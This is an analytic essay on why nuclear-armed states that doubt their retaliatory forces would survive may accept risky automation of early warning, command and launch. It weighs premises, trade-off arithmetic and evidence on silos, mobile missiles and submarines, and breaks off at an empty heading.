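# Why insecure nuclear-armed states may automate early warning, delivery and launch

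## Second strikes, warning systems and what it means to automate them

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Each of the nine states that own such weapons depends on nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures it uses to decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. Machines have done part of this work since the 1960s, and governments can give them more of it. Automation here means having a machine perform a task that a person did before. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued that the governments most willing to accept risky forms of automation are those that doubt they could strike back after a nuclear attack. The central ideas in this argument come from the late 1950s, when American strategists worked out what striking back would require.

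### The second strike

Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a state deters attack with the weapons it could still use after the enemy had struck first, rather than with its whole arsenal. Most Western commentators at the time believed that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other more or less automatically. Wohlstetter said deterrence required "a capability to strike second". This is now usually called second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear first strike.

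A country can own nuclear bombs and still be unable to strike back after an attack, as Wohlstetter showed with an example from the journalist Richard Rovere. In the example, the Soviet Union has ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States has ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that aggression would still be madness, since ten hydrogen bombs do terrible damage. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to stand just outside the bomb crater, each would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

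A retaliatory force must do more than survive. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which it must clear to retaliate. It must run steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without false alarms or accidents; survive the enemy's attack; make and communicate the decision to retaliate; reach enemy territory with enough fuel; get through the air defences; and destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation. The weapons best at surviving, such as missile submarines and bombers on airborne patrol, did badly at receiving orders, because an enemy could jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that sent the orders. So a state may doubt its second strike even if nobody can find its submarines. Much of the case for automating command and control starts from that doubt.

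The doubt may also be wrong. In 1961, US satellite images showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than American officials had feared when Wohlstetter was writing. "Insecurity" here therefore means a state's doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike, or avoid defeat in a conventional war, whether or not that doubt is justified.

### First-strike stability

If each side can destroy the other's weapons by shooting first, each has a reason to strike quickly and knows that the other does too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this alone could drive two rational opponents to war. He gave the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to.

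The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, where Schelling (1980) sets out the arithmetic. Each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at *h*, suffering such an attack at −*h*, and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each also reckons with some probability *P* that the other will attack irrationally. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is the better choice as long as

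*P* < 1 − *h*.

When *h* is 0.5, a state will strike first only if there is at least an even chance that its opponent will attack for no good reason, but when *h* is 0.9, a one-in-ten chance is enough.

Schelling then lets surprise succeed only with probability *Q*. For two evenly matched states, the condition becomes *P* < 1 − *Qh*. If *h* stays at 0.9 and *Q* falls to 0.2, the level of suspicion the two states can tolerate rises from 10 per cent to 82 per cent. A secure second-strike capability has the same effect as a low *Q*. It makes a first strike less likely to succeed, so states can tolerate considerable fear of attack without striking first. Schelling drew the odd but correct conclusion that a state can gain by giving up some of its own ability to surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's alert system. First-strike stability means that neither side gains by striking first,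 even in a crisis.

In this simple version, suspicion does not feed on itself. Either the danger of an irrational attack is large enough to make someone shoot, or nobody does. Suspicion starts to feed on itself once the two sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A system may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, and for a given budget, reducing one error means accepting more of the other. A frightened state will set its system to react to weaker evidence. That raises the chance that it attacks by mistake, which gives its opponent a reason to make its own system more sensitive. As Schelling noted, this is only a tendency. An opponent who is quicker to react is also harder to surprise, which removes some of the temptation to attack. The model does not include machine learning, but it already captures a recurring worry in the later literature,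 that a state can protect itself better against surprise while making the two states less safe as a pair.

### From sensor to launch

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes or less, and one fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan may take only a few minutes.

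Infrared satellites usually detect a launch first, from the heat of the rocket's exhaust. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) cites a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command centre after three to four minutes. Ground-based radars then search for the missile once it rises above their horizon. Russia and the United States require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before they authorise a retaliatory launch, and China appears to be building a similar system. Before that decision, machines do most of the detecting, processing and alerting.

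Officers at the warning centre judge whether the alarm is real and whether to pass it up. The leader then has to decide whether to launch at once, wait to see whether anything explodes, or treat the report as an error. Launching when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed, is called launch on warning. There is no public evidence that any state has let a machine make the leader's choice in normal operation, though the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could reportedly pass on launch authority if the leadership fell silent. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing the president's decision.

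Transmission is much more automatic. In the United States, a person must activate the Emergency Action Message, the coded order to launch. The system then carries it to commanders in the field without further human help, as Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Horowitz and colleagues also mention automated systems for rapidly retargeting missiles, along with rockets that beam launch codes down to the silos if other links have failed. Crews ordinarily still carry out the launch itself. After launch, the missile guides itself, and nobody can reliably call it back.

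If warheads will arrive in 30 minutes, a leader who wants to fire before they land has perhaps ten minutes to decide, because the alert, radar confirmation, transmission and launch procedure take up the rest. A missile from a nearby submarine may leave almost no time. Automating the steps before and after the decision can give the leader more time to make it, so automation does not always reduce human control. Kristensen and Korda write that artificial intelligence now contributes to many command-and-control systems. They assume that it mainly plays a supporting role, such as predicting maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, but secrecy makes this hard to check.

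### Always and never

Nuclear organisations must ensure that their weapons are *always* ready when a legitimate order comes and *never* go off without one. Horowitz and colleagues take this "always/never dilemma" from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considered it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. Most measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. A lock that needs a code from the capital prevents a rogue launch, but also prevents retaliation if the capital is destroyed. Giving commanders launch authority in advance solves that problem, but lets more people start a war.

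Bombers once made the dilemma less severe because they could take off without committing to an attack. Under the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, as Wohlstetter described it, crews took off on an ambiguous warning and turned back unless they were ordered to continue. No comparable procedure exists for a missile in flight, so he expected a decision to fire one to require much clearer evidence, take longer, and be less likely to happen at all.

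States have settled the trade-off differently. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from the launchers and, as far as outsiders can tell, so does Israel. China and India have long done the same with most of theirs, though both may have begun to put a few on deployed missiles. Separate storage strongly favours "never", the requirement that no weapon be used by accident or without authority. That suits peacetime, but it worries a government that expects a sudden attack on its storage sites.

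Automation can make a mistaken launch more or less likely, depending on what is automated. Machines that check codes or cross-check sensors can help prevent unauthorised or mistaken launches. Launching automatically when communications fail makes retaliation more certain, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that only the communications had failed.

### Rules, learning and loops

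An automated system can be rule-based or use machine learning. In a rule-based system, engineers write if-then instructions for each situation. Airline autopilots and the controls of nuclear power plants largely work this way. Such systems can be very reliable in situations their designers foresaw, but poor in others. In machine learning, an algorithm derives patterns from data. This can cope with problems too messy for rules, but the result depends on the data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that there is no large set of data on real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train an early warning algorithm on simulated ones. Opponents may also craft inputs that fool the algorithm.

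Horowitz and colleagues generally use "automated" and "autonomous" to mean rule-based systems, although their subtitle mentions artificial intelligence, which people now read as machine learning. In 2019 they judged machine learning too immature to operate without human control in nuclear forces, and doubted that cautious bureaucracies would adopt it early there. The claim that insecure states accept more automation does not depend on that judgment, and could hold for a system as simple as a seismic sensor wired to a transmitter.

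Automated systems also differ in the role they leave to people. With a human *in* the loop, the machine stops and waits for someone to approve the action. With a human *on* the loop, it goes ahead unless a supervisor steps in, which the 2019 paper calls supervised autonomy. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts without supervision for some period. The human's role does not depend on how sophisticated the technique is. A very simple rule-based device can run unsupervised, and a sophisticated learning system may only draw an analyst's attention to a picture. A person's formal role also does not determine how much control they really have. In 2003 the operators of US Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq were in the loop, with the final say over firing, when they trusted a mistaken radar system and shot down two friendly aircraft. This tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence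 is called automation bias.

### Escalation that nobody chose

A state can escalate deliberately, but automation mostly raises fears of unintended escalation. One form is accidental escalation, which results from malfunction, human error or loss of control. In 1983, a Soviet duty officer correctly reported a satellite warning as a malfunction. If the Soviet Union had launched in response to that false alarm, the escalation would have been accidental. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, so the evidence consists of near misses.

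Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee that its action will escalate the conflict. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess to have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional, and they succeeded. If Pakistan had read the strikes as the start of an attempt to disarm it and turned to its nuclear weapons, India would have escalated the war inadvertently. Better engineering would not have prevented this, because every weapon would have worked as intended.

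In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two nuclear-armed states against each other. Hypothetically, it could feed false data into one state's warning system so that the state appears to be under attack by its rival. Horowitz's 2026 article lists hacking and spoofing by third parties among the weaknesses of warning algorithms.

### The nine arsenals

Nuclear-armed states differ enormously in what they could lose to a first strike. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 Russia and the United States held about 83 per cent of the world's warheads available for use. In the table, "deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while the stockpile also includes stored warheads but not retired ones. Outside estimates like these have become harder to make since February 2026, when the New START treaty expired, ending official data on Russian and US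 strategic deployments. The figures for North Korea and Israel, and the small deployed numbers for China and India, are particularly uncertain.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Main delivery systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silo-based and mobile intercontinental missiles, submarines, bombers; many shorter-range weapons |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Silo-based intercontinental missiles, submarines, bombers; some fighter aircraft |
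| China | 620 | 34 | Silo-based and mobile land missiles, submarines, a few bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines; fighter aircraft with cruise missiles |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Submarines only |
| India | 190 | 12 | Land missiles, fighter aircraft, a young submarine force |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Land missiles, fighter aircraft; sea-launched cruise missile in development |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Land missiles, fighter aircraft, possibly submarine-launched cruise missiles |
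| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land missiles of short to intercontinental range; submarine missiles tested but not thought operational |
| **Total** | **9,745** | **4,012** | |

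## The argument that insecure states will automate

Horowitz and colleagues expect most nuclear-armed states to be wary of automating early warning or command much further, because governments know about automation bias. They allow two exceptions. A state might add machines that help its officers catch false alarms, or it might fear for its second strike and believe that more automation would deter an attacker. More broadly, they argue that states with this fear are more likely to automate in risky ways. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* restates this argument by saying that the surer a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt artificial intelligence in dangerous ways. Both versions assume other things are equal and concern only risky automation, so a confident state might still automate its maintenance schedules.

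The argument needs four premises:

1. The state doubts that it could retaliate after a first strike.
2. Automation would make retaliation likelier.
3. That gain outweighs the added risk of accidental war.
4. The state has no better remedy at hand.

Neither work lists them this way, and the fourth gets the least attention. The 2026 article mentions it in a footnote, which says that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launch vehicles might reduce the need for dangerous uses of artificial intelligence.

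The first premise depends on what a state's decision-makers believe, so it can hold even if their doubt is mistaken. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, describes a state that adopts untested technology merely because it believes a rival's artificial intelligence could defeat its retaliatory forces. People within one country may also disagree. Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave the United States too little time to respond, and that it may need an automated system to guarantee retaliation (summarised in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*). Senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting artificial intelligence at the core of the nuclear forces, and Horowitz suggests that confidence in the existing second strike may be one reason.

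*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Losing ground is different from being weak, since a weak state can be stable and a fairly strong one can be in decline. A government that expects its position to worsen has a reason to automate before its second-strike capability is in danger.

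### Losing the weapons and losing the order

An attacker can defeat a second strike by destroying either the weapons or the leaders, sensors and communication links needed to order a launch. Wohlstetter treated the survival of this command system as a separate hurdle. *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (Carter 1985), by a physicist who later became US defence secretary, uses a hypothetical limited war to show how fragile command can be. The war ends as planned only if eight steps go right in sequence. Carter gave each step an arbitrary 10 per cent chance of failure, which left the plan with only a 43 per cent chance of success.

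A state's command system can be vulnerable even when its nuclear forces are not. In the 1980s the United States had missiles on land, missiles at sea and a bomber fleet. Yet *Panic at the Pentagon*, a 1986 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a study for Congress by the analyst Bruce Blair had apparently found the communications system vulnerable to a Soviet decapitation strike. In *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair traced three decades of American attempts to fix the problem with new procedures, backup channels and survival tactics, and still found weaknesses.

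Command may well be an easier target than delivery systems. Press (2019) estimated in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets directly associated with its delivery systems. An attacker may only need to disable command long enough to delay the launch order until other weapons have destroyed the missiles and bombers.

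The two weaknesses call for different kinds of automation. A government that worries about losing its weapons in an attack might want faster automated warning, so that it can get its bombers off the ground or launch its missiles before the warheads arrive. It might also want unmanned delivery platforms that can patrol longer than crewed ones, leaving fewer weapons at known bases. A government that worries about losing command of its forces might want networks that reroute messages around destroyed links, or unmanned aircraft that stand in for lost satellites. At the extreme, it might want automatic retaliation. Faster warning also helps this government by giving leaders a chance to decide or escape before they are cut off.

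A state may fear losing its weapons or losing the ability to command them, and most forms of automation that address one problem do little for the other. Automatic retaliation is useless to a state whose missiles have been destroyed. An unmanned bomber that survives the attack still needs an order, and with nobody aboard it depends more heavily on the radio link that the attacker is trying to cut. Horowitz and colleagues tend to treat the two problems as one. They write that a state which fears for its command and control might automate early warning, target selection or launch, or deploy autonomous platforms with greater endurance. But greater endurance protects only the aircraft, not the headquarters. In a 2020 talk for US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, Horowitz predicted that North Korea should in theory be interested in autonomy of all kinds, especially unmanned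 nuclear vehicles, and gave its fear of decapitation, an attack on its leadership, as one reason. That fear is a better reason for wanting resilient communications or automatic retaliation. To be useful, the argument therefore has to specify which vulnerability worries a state before predicting what it will automate.

### A rule for the trade-off

Some simple arithmetic shows how the second and third premises fit together. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from none of the works discussed here. Let *a*₀ be the chance, over some period, that the state suffers a disarming attack if it does not automate, and *a*₁ the chance if it does. Let *D* be the cost of such an attack, *f* the added chance of accidental war that automation brings, and *W* the cost of that war. Automating is then worthwhile if

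(*a*₀ − *a*₁)·*D* > *f*·*W*.

Suppose that a disarming attack and an accidental war would be equally bad (*D* = *W*), and that the machine adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidental war (*f* = 0.001). For a secure state, automation might lower the chance of a disarming attack by only 0.0001. That is a tenth of the added risk of accidental war, so the state should leave the task to people. For an insecure state, the same machine might lower the chance of attack by 0.005, which is five times the added risk, so the state automates.

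A secure and an insecure government may reach different decisions about automation even if they see the same faults in the same machine and dread nuclear war equally. Horowitz and colleagues write that insecure states may be "more accepting of risk", which could suggest a difference in temperament, but the argument doesn't depend on one. A cautious government may accept a dangerous machine because it thinks going without one is more dangerous.

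The left-hand side depends on the difference between *a*₀ and *a*₁, so a state can face a high chance of attack and still gain nothing from automating. If an enemy could destroy every one of its missiles whatever the warning system or launch procedure, *a*₀ and *a*₁ would be the same. Automation may therefore appeal most to states that are vulnerable but could still save some of their missiles, and less to the most vulnerable states.

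The right-hand side can also vary. If a machine reduces the chance of accidental war, *f* is negative and a secure state should want it too. This fits Horowitz and colleagues' exception for machines that catch false alarms. *D* and *W* can also differ. A disarming strike on remote silos could spare most cities, whereas an accidental launch could provoke a full attack. If *W* were more than five times *D*, the insecure state in the example would also refuse to automate.

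A government has to apply the rule using its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the secure state believes automation would lower the chance of attack by 0.005, when the true figure is 0.0001. If it automates, it lowers the chance of attack by 0.0001 but adds a 0.001 chance of an accidental war that would be just as bad, so its false sense of insecurity has made it less safe by its own standards. The rule also includes only the state's own losses, although an accidental war would harm its rivals as well.

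### Whether automation would strengthen the second strike

Automation can deter an attack only if the potential attacker knows about it and believes it works. This is hard to achieve because a state cannot display software in a parade as it can missiles. Horowitz and colleagues use an analogy from the strategist Herman Kahn, who compared a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows he can no longer turn. A state that automates its response but cannot prove it loses flexibility without gaining deterrence.

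The Soviet Union apparently did not try to advertise Perimeter, its reported system for passing on launch authority. Former Soviet officers gave a different reason for building it. They said leaders who trusted the system would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning, since retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. This benefit belongs on the right-hand side of the rule. The system might lower *f* by making leaders more patient, but the chance that it malfunctions raises *f*. It is impossible to tell from interviews which effect was larger.

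Automation can also weaken the second strike. An enemy who gets into the software might be able to stop retaliation altogether, which Schwartz and Horowitz count among the main dangers of automated nuclear systems. Unmanned aircraft may appeal to less powerful nuclear states as a low-cost alternative to bombers with crews, but Horowitz and colleagues warn that the cheaper ones are unlikely to survive as well as the expensive ones. In each of these cases, *a*₁ may be no lower than *a*₀. If so, the case for automating fails even without considering the risk of accidents.

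### Leaders who want control

Horowitz's 2026 article gives the main objection to the third premise. Drawing on the political scientist Dan Reiter, Horowitz argues that leaders generally avoid tying their hands in a conflict, and they have strong reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. Armed forces also want reliable equipment and full control over anything capable of mass destruction. They test new systems at length, and the difficulty of validating systems that use artificial intelligence is already a key obstacle to the US military's adoption of the technology. Horowitz accepts that a military that seriously fears decapitation might in theory consider fully automating its early warning, but he thinks this is less likely in practice as armed forces learn more about how algorithms fail.

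Testing will not establish the value of *f*. In 2007 a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Engineers could repeat that flight, but nobody can rehearse a nuclear attack under real conditions, and a system that performs well through years of peace may lead its owners to trust it too much. A government that does not know *f* may assume it is large and decide not to automate, as the objection predicts, or it may treat *f* as zero, particularly if it is overconfident in new technology.

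The wish to keep control also restrains some leaders less than others. A president who expects to stay alive and in contact with the forces throughout a war gives up a great deal by automating the response, but one who expects to die in the first ten minutes gives up much less, because a human decision may not be possible by then anyway. Automation can also be partial. By most accounts, the Soviet leadership meant to switch Perimeter on only in a crisis, and even then officers in a bunker would have carried out the launch. The objection is therefore strongest against the most extreme form of automation, a machine that runs permanently and fires by itself, and much weaker against automated warning or message routing, where leaders keep the decision.

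Some leaders may even want to give up some control over nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, and that automating the threat could make it more believable. They tested the idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help, and the form of the warning varied at random. All three studies produced some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or more effective than explicit threats that people would carry out, though the results were not consistent. Members of the public, but not members of parliament, also thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely.

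These experiments measured how targets respond to a hypothetical threat, so they cannot show that any leader would make it. But they weaken the assumption that leaders will always refuse to bind themselves. They also complicate the insecurity argument, because the hypothetical Russia uses automation to help it take territory. A state with a secure second strike could do the same, so an automated launch system would not prove that its owner felt insecure.

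### Submarines, spare radios and other substitutes

The fourth premise is probably the weakest, because states could protect a second strike long before they could consider machine learning. They can put missiles in hardened silos, on trucks or in submarines. Carter noted that a submarine force does not need fast communications or reliable warning to do its job. If the submarines are safe, leaders can wait until they know what has happened, which removes much of the reason to automate warning or launch.

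States can also protect command without automating it. From 1961 until at least the time Carter was writing, the US Air Force always had a command aircraft in the air with a general on board. Modified Boeing 747s stood ready for the president. Other aircraft could relay a launch order to submerged submarines through an antenna several miles long, and planners had considered firing a rocket that carried a tape recording of the order. Each of these links was vulnerable, but an attacker would have to defeat all of them. Carter did not think that money could remove the uncertainty of nuclear war. The whole American system of command, communications, warning and intelligence took about a tenth of the spending on strategic forces, or a little over one per cent of the defence budget, which looks cheap for a superpower.

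Substitutes of this kind can change the rule's result. Suppose the insecure state builds a few submarines and duplicates its communications, so that automation would lower the chance of attack by only 0.0005 instead of 0.005. With *f* still at 0.001, automation is no longer worthwhile. Horowitz's footnote points to a problem for arms control, since a treaty that limits warheads or launchers could make risky automation more attractive if it left a state feeling exposed.

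Defenders of the insecurity argument can reply that many states lack the money for these substitutes or cannot develop them soon enough. Press expects rich states with long nuclear experience to keep their forces secure far more easily than states with small arsenals and rudimentary command systems, whose few mobile command posts may be especially vulnerable. Even the Soviet Union struggled to keep its submarines safe. India and North Korea have yet to build mature submarine forces, and a submarine due in fifteen years will not reassure a government that fears an attack this year.

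Geography can rule out a remedy even when a state can afford it. Carter estimated that a command aircraft on the runway needs several minutes to board its crew, start its engines, taxi and take off, which leaves little margin when a missile from an offshore submarine arrives in ten. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are even shorter, so a command aircraft there would have to be in the air all the time. A small country also has fewer roads on which to hide mobile missiles.

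The alternatives to automation are not always safer. Press lists the measures vulnerable states have traditionally taken. They can build more weapons, which may start an arms race, or keep forces on higher alert, which makes an accidental war more likely. They can also disperse their weapons, but unless they disperse the ability to launch as well, killing a few leaders would still disable the whole force. Dispersing that ability means giving local commanders the authority to launch in advance (predelegation), which creates a danger of unauthorised use. A government in this position may have to choose between automation and predelegation without fully trusting either the machine or the commanders.

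Poverty also weakens the case for automation, which Horowitz and colleagues do not explore. A state that cannot afford spare communications will probably struggle to pay for good sensors, secure software and years of testing, so its machine is likely to be worse than a rich state's. If *f* for the insecure state is 0.01 instead of 0.001, a reduction of 0.005 in the chance of attack no longer justifies the risk, and the state should refuse to automate, even though the argument expects such a state to accept. It might still go ahead if it underestimated *f*, which a government without a serious testing programme could easily do.

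## How vulnerable retaliatory forces are, and what AI changes

The argument's first premise requires only that a government doubt its retaliatory forces would survive an attack. Whether that doubt is justified still matters, because better information might reassure the government, but only if the doubt is unfounded. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known case that the danger is real. It argues that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals from counterforce attacks, which are meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them.

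States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them, or owning too many for an attacker to destroy. Lieber and Press think that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, that better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and that arms cuts since the Cold War have left attackers fewer targets. Their clearest evidence concerns silos. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), their own short version of the article, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. If an attacker fired two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each shot succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two in 2017.

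Missiles have become more accurate mainly through better guidance and more precise submarine navigation, with little contribution from artificial intelligence (AI). Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think quantum sensors could eventually make missiles accurate to within a few metres. A tenfold gain in accuracy lets an attacker use a warhead a thousand times less powerful with the same chance of destroying a silo. By their estimate, that could cut the deaths from an attack on American silos from between 1 and 7 million to between 10,000 and 40,000, which might make a leader more willing to consider such an attack.

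A state with vulnerable silos can still launch its missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. The dispute over weapons meant to survive an attack and be used in retaliation is mostly about whether they can stay hidden, and AI matters much more for these weapons than for silos.

### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. To destroy one, an attacker has to find it, determine its position precisely enough to aim, track it, and strike before it moves away. The attacker also has to do this for every other launcher at nearly the same time.

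Satellites with ordinary cameras are poor at finding launchers because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases. A satellite could have seen all four at once in less than 1 per cent of the hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but good coverage is expensive. Fetter and Sankaran draw on a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office. By its figures, 88 radar satellites, at about $1 billion each, would keep a given area in view 75 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, but each surveys about a hundredth as much ground as one in the study. Matching one of those satellites would therefore take about a hundred of ICEYE's, at a total of $500 million to $1 billion,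 so on these rough figures the cost has halved at best. MacDonald (2021) simulated radar constellations and the attacks they could support in the doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek*, and found that tracking launchers took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system.

AI can help most with sorting through the images. The policy analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast on AI. The United States probably gathers more satellite and signals data than its analysts can digest, and Chinese military parades provide pictures of launchers for training an algorithm. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search and then bomb by orders of magnitude.

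The algorithm would have to be extremely accurate. Fetter and Sankaran note that if it mistook one in 10,000 other vehicles for a launcher, it could still produce about a hundred false targets for every real one. That ratio implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher, so an attacker who already knew which district to search would do better. They also describe a US Air Force program trained to recognise a single missile seen at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a 90 per cent success rate. Image recognition has improved so much since that test became public in 2021 that the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to current systems. But an attacker still can't test an algorithm against decoys that the enemy keeps hidden until a war.

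Many of the countermeasures are simple. Crews can drive at night or under cloud, park in tunnels, hang netting over roads and send out decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other scholars underestimate mobile missiles because they implicitly assume that crews operate them badly. On this account, simple operating habits are enough to keep the missiles safe today if crews adopt them.

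AI helps an attacker least with the strike itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that an attacker who has located a launcher must still send its position to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive. If that takes 30 minutes, a launcher that can drive in any direction at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres by then. Halving the delay would cut that area to a quarter.

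An attacker can try to cover the whole area a mobile launcher could have reached with nuclear explosions. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes between several and a dozen warheads per launcher if the launcher has to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or leave them. Attacking 50 launchers with 36 warheads each would take 1,800 warheads, slightly more than the United States has deployed. The attacker could instead send new coordinates to the missile in flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

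The attacker's chance of destroying a given launcher is the product of its chances of success at each of the four steps. If each chance is 90 per cent, the attacker destroys the launcher 66 per cent of the time. Software that guaranteed that the attacker found the launcher would raise this only to 73 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the attacker would need a success rate of almost 99 per cent at every step.

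### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. An attacker has to detect a faint trace, distinguish the missile submarine from a merchant ship or a decoy, locate it precisely enough to shoot, and get a weapon there. Navies mainly detect submarines by sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it and adds background noise. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as Winter-Levy mentions.

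AI could help detect and classify submarines by combining sonar with magnetic readings, radar images of wakes and intercepted signals, but it cannot recover a signal that never reaches a sensor. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no surface wave that radar can detect. Its magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a conventional magnetometer can detect a well-protected submarine only within a few hundred metres. A quantum device at the theoretical limit might detect one from 10 kilometres away.

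In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021), a former US arms control negotiator, expected the nuclear powers to lose the ability to hide their mobile missiles and submarines at about the same time, 20 or 25 years later. She had long doubted that anyone could make submarines easy to find at sea, but changed her mind partly because of quantum sensing. Fetter and Sankaran's numbers make her forecast hard to accept for American submarines, which can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Scanning that area once a day using sensors with a range of 5 kilometres would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones. Even a daily scan would be too infrequent, since a submarine moving at 5 knots travels more than 200 kilometres in a day.

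Other countries' submarines have less ocean to hide in. Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. British and Chinese submarines must also pass through known narrow waters. Horowitz thinks batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve before anyone could deploy the many sensors needed to monitor even these passages.

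A submarine that has got through is difficult to follow. Small underwater drones lack power and cannot easily transmit what they find, and Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. The submarine could also release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors can help protect them. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

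### An attack without warning

Most of these obstacles depend on the target having had time to hide. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. The longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, begins with a state at peace, with its mobile launchers in their garrisons, its bombers at their airfields and most of its submarines in port. The attacker then has to find only a few submarines at sea and destroy everything else before a launch order goes out. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, and Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and respond.

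In this scenario, AI mainly speeds up engineering, automating so much design and development that the leading state can afford huge numbers of satellites and interceptors. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years once the lead was large enough. The analysis is qualitative and leaves politics aside. The scenario also depends on the victim not raising its alert level while the attacker builds, and on a missile defence that can stop whatever weapons survive the attack.

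A threatened state could respond by keeping more launchers and submarines away from their bases, which requires no advanced technology. But moving them out during a crisis can be dangerous. As Fetter and Sankaran point out, satellites that cannot track launchers continuously might still reveal that crews are preparing to leave. An attacker who thought war was imminent would then have a reason to strike before the launchers left.

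### How many weapons survive

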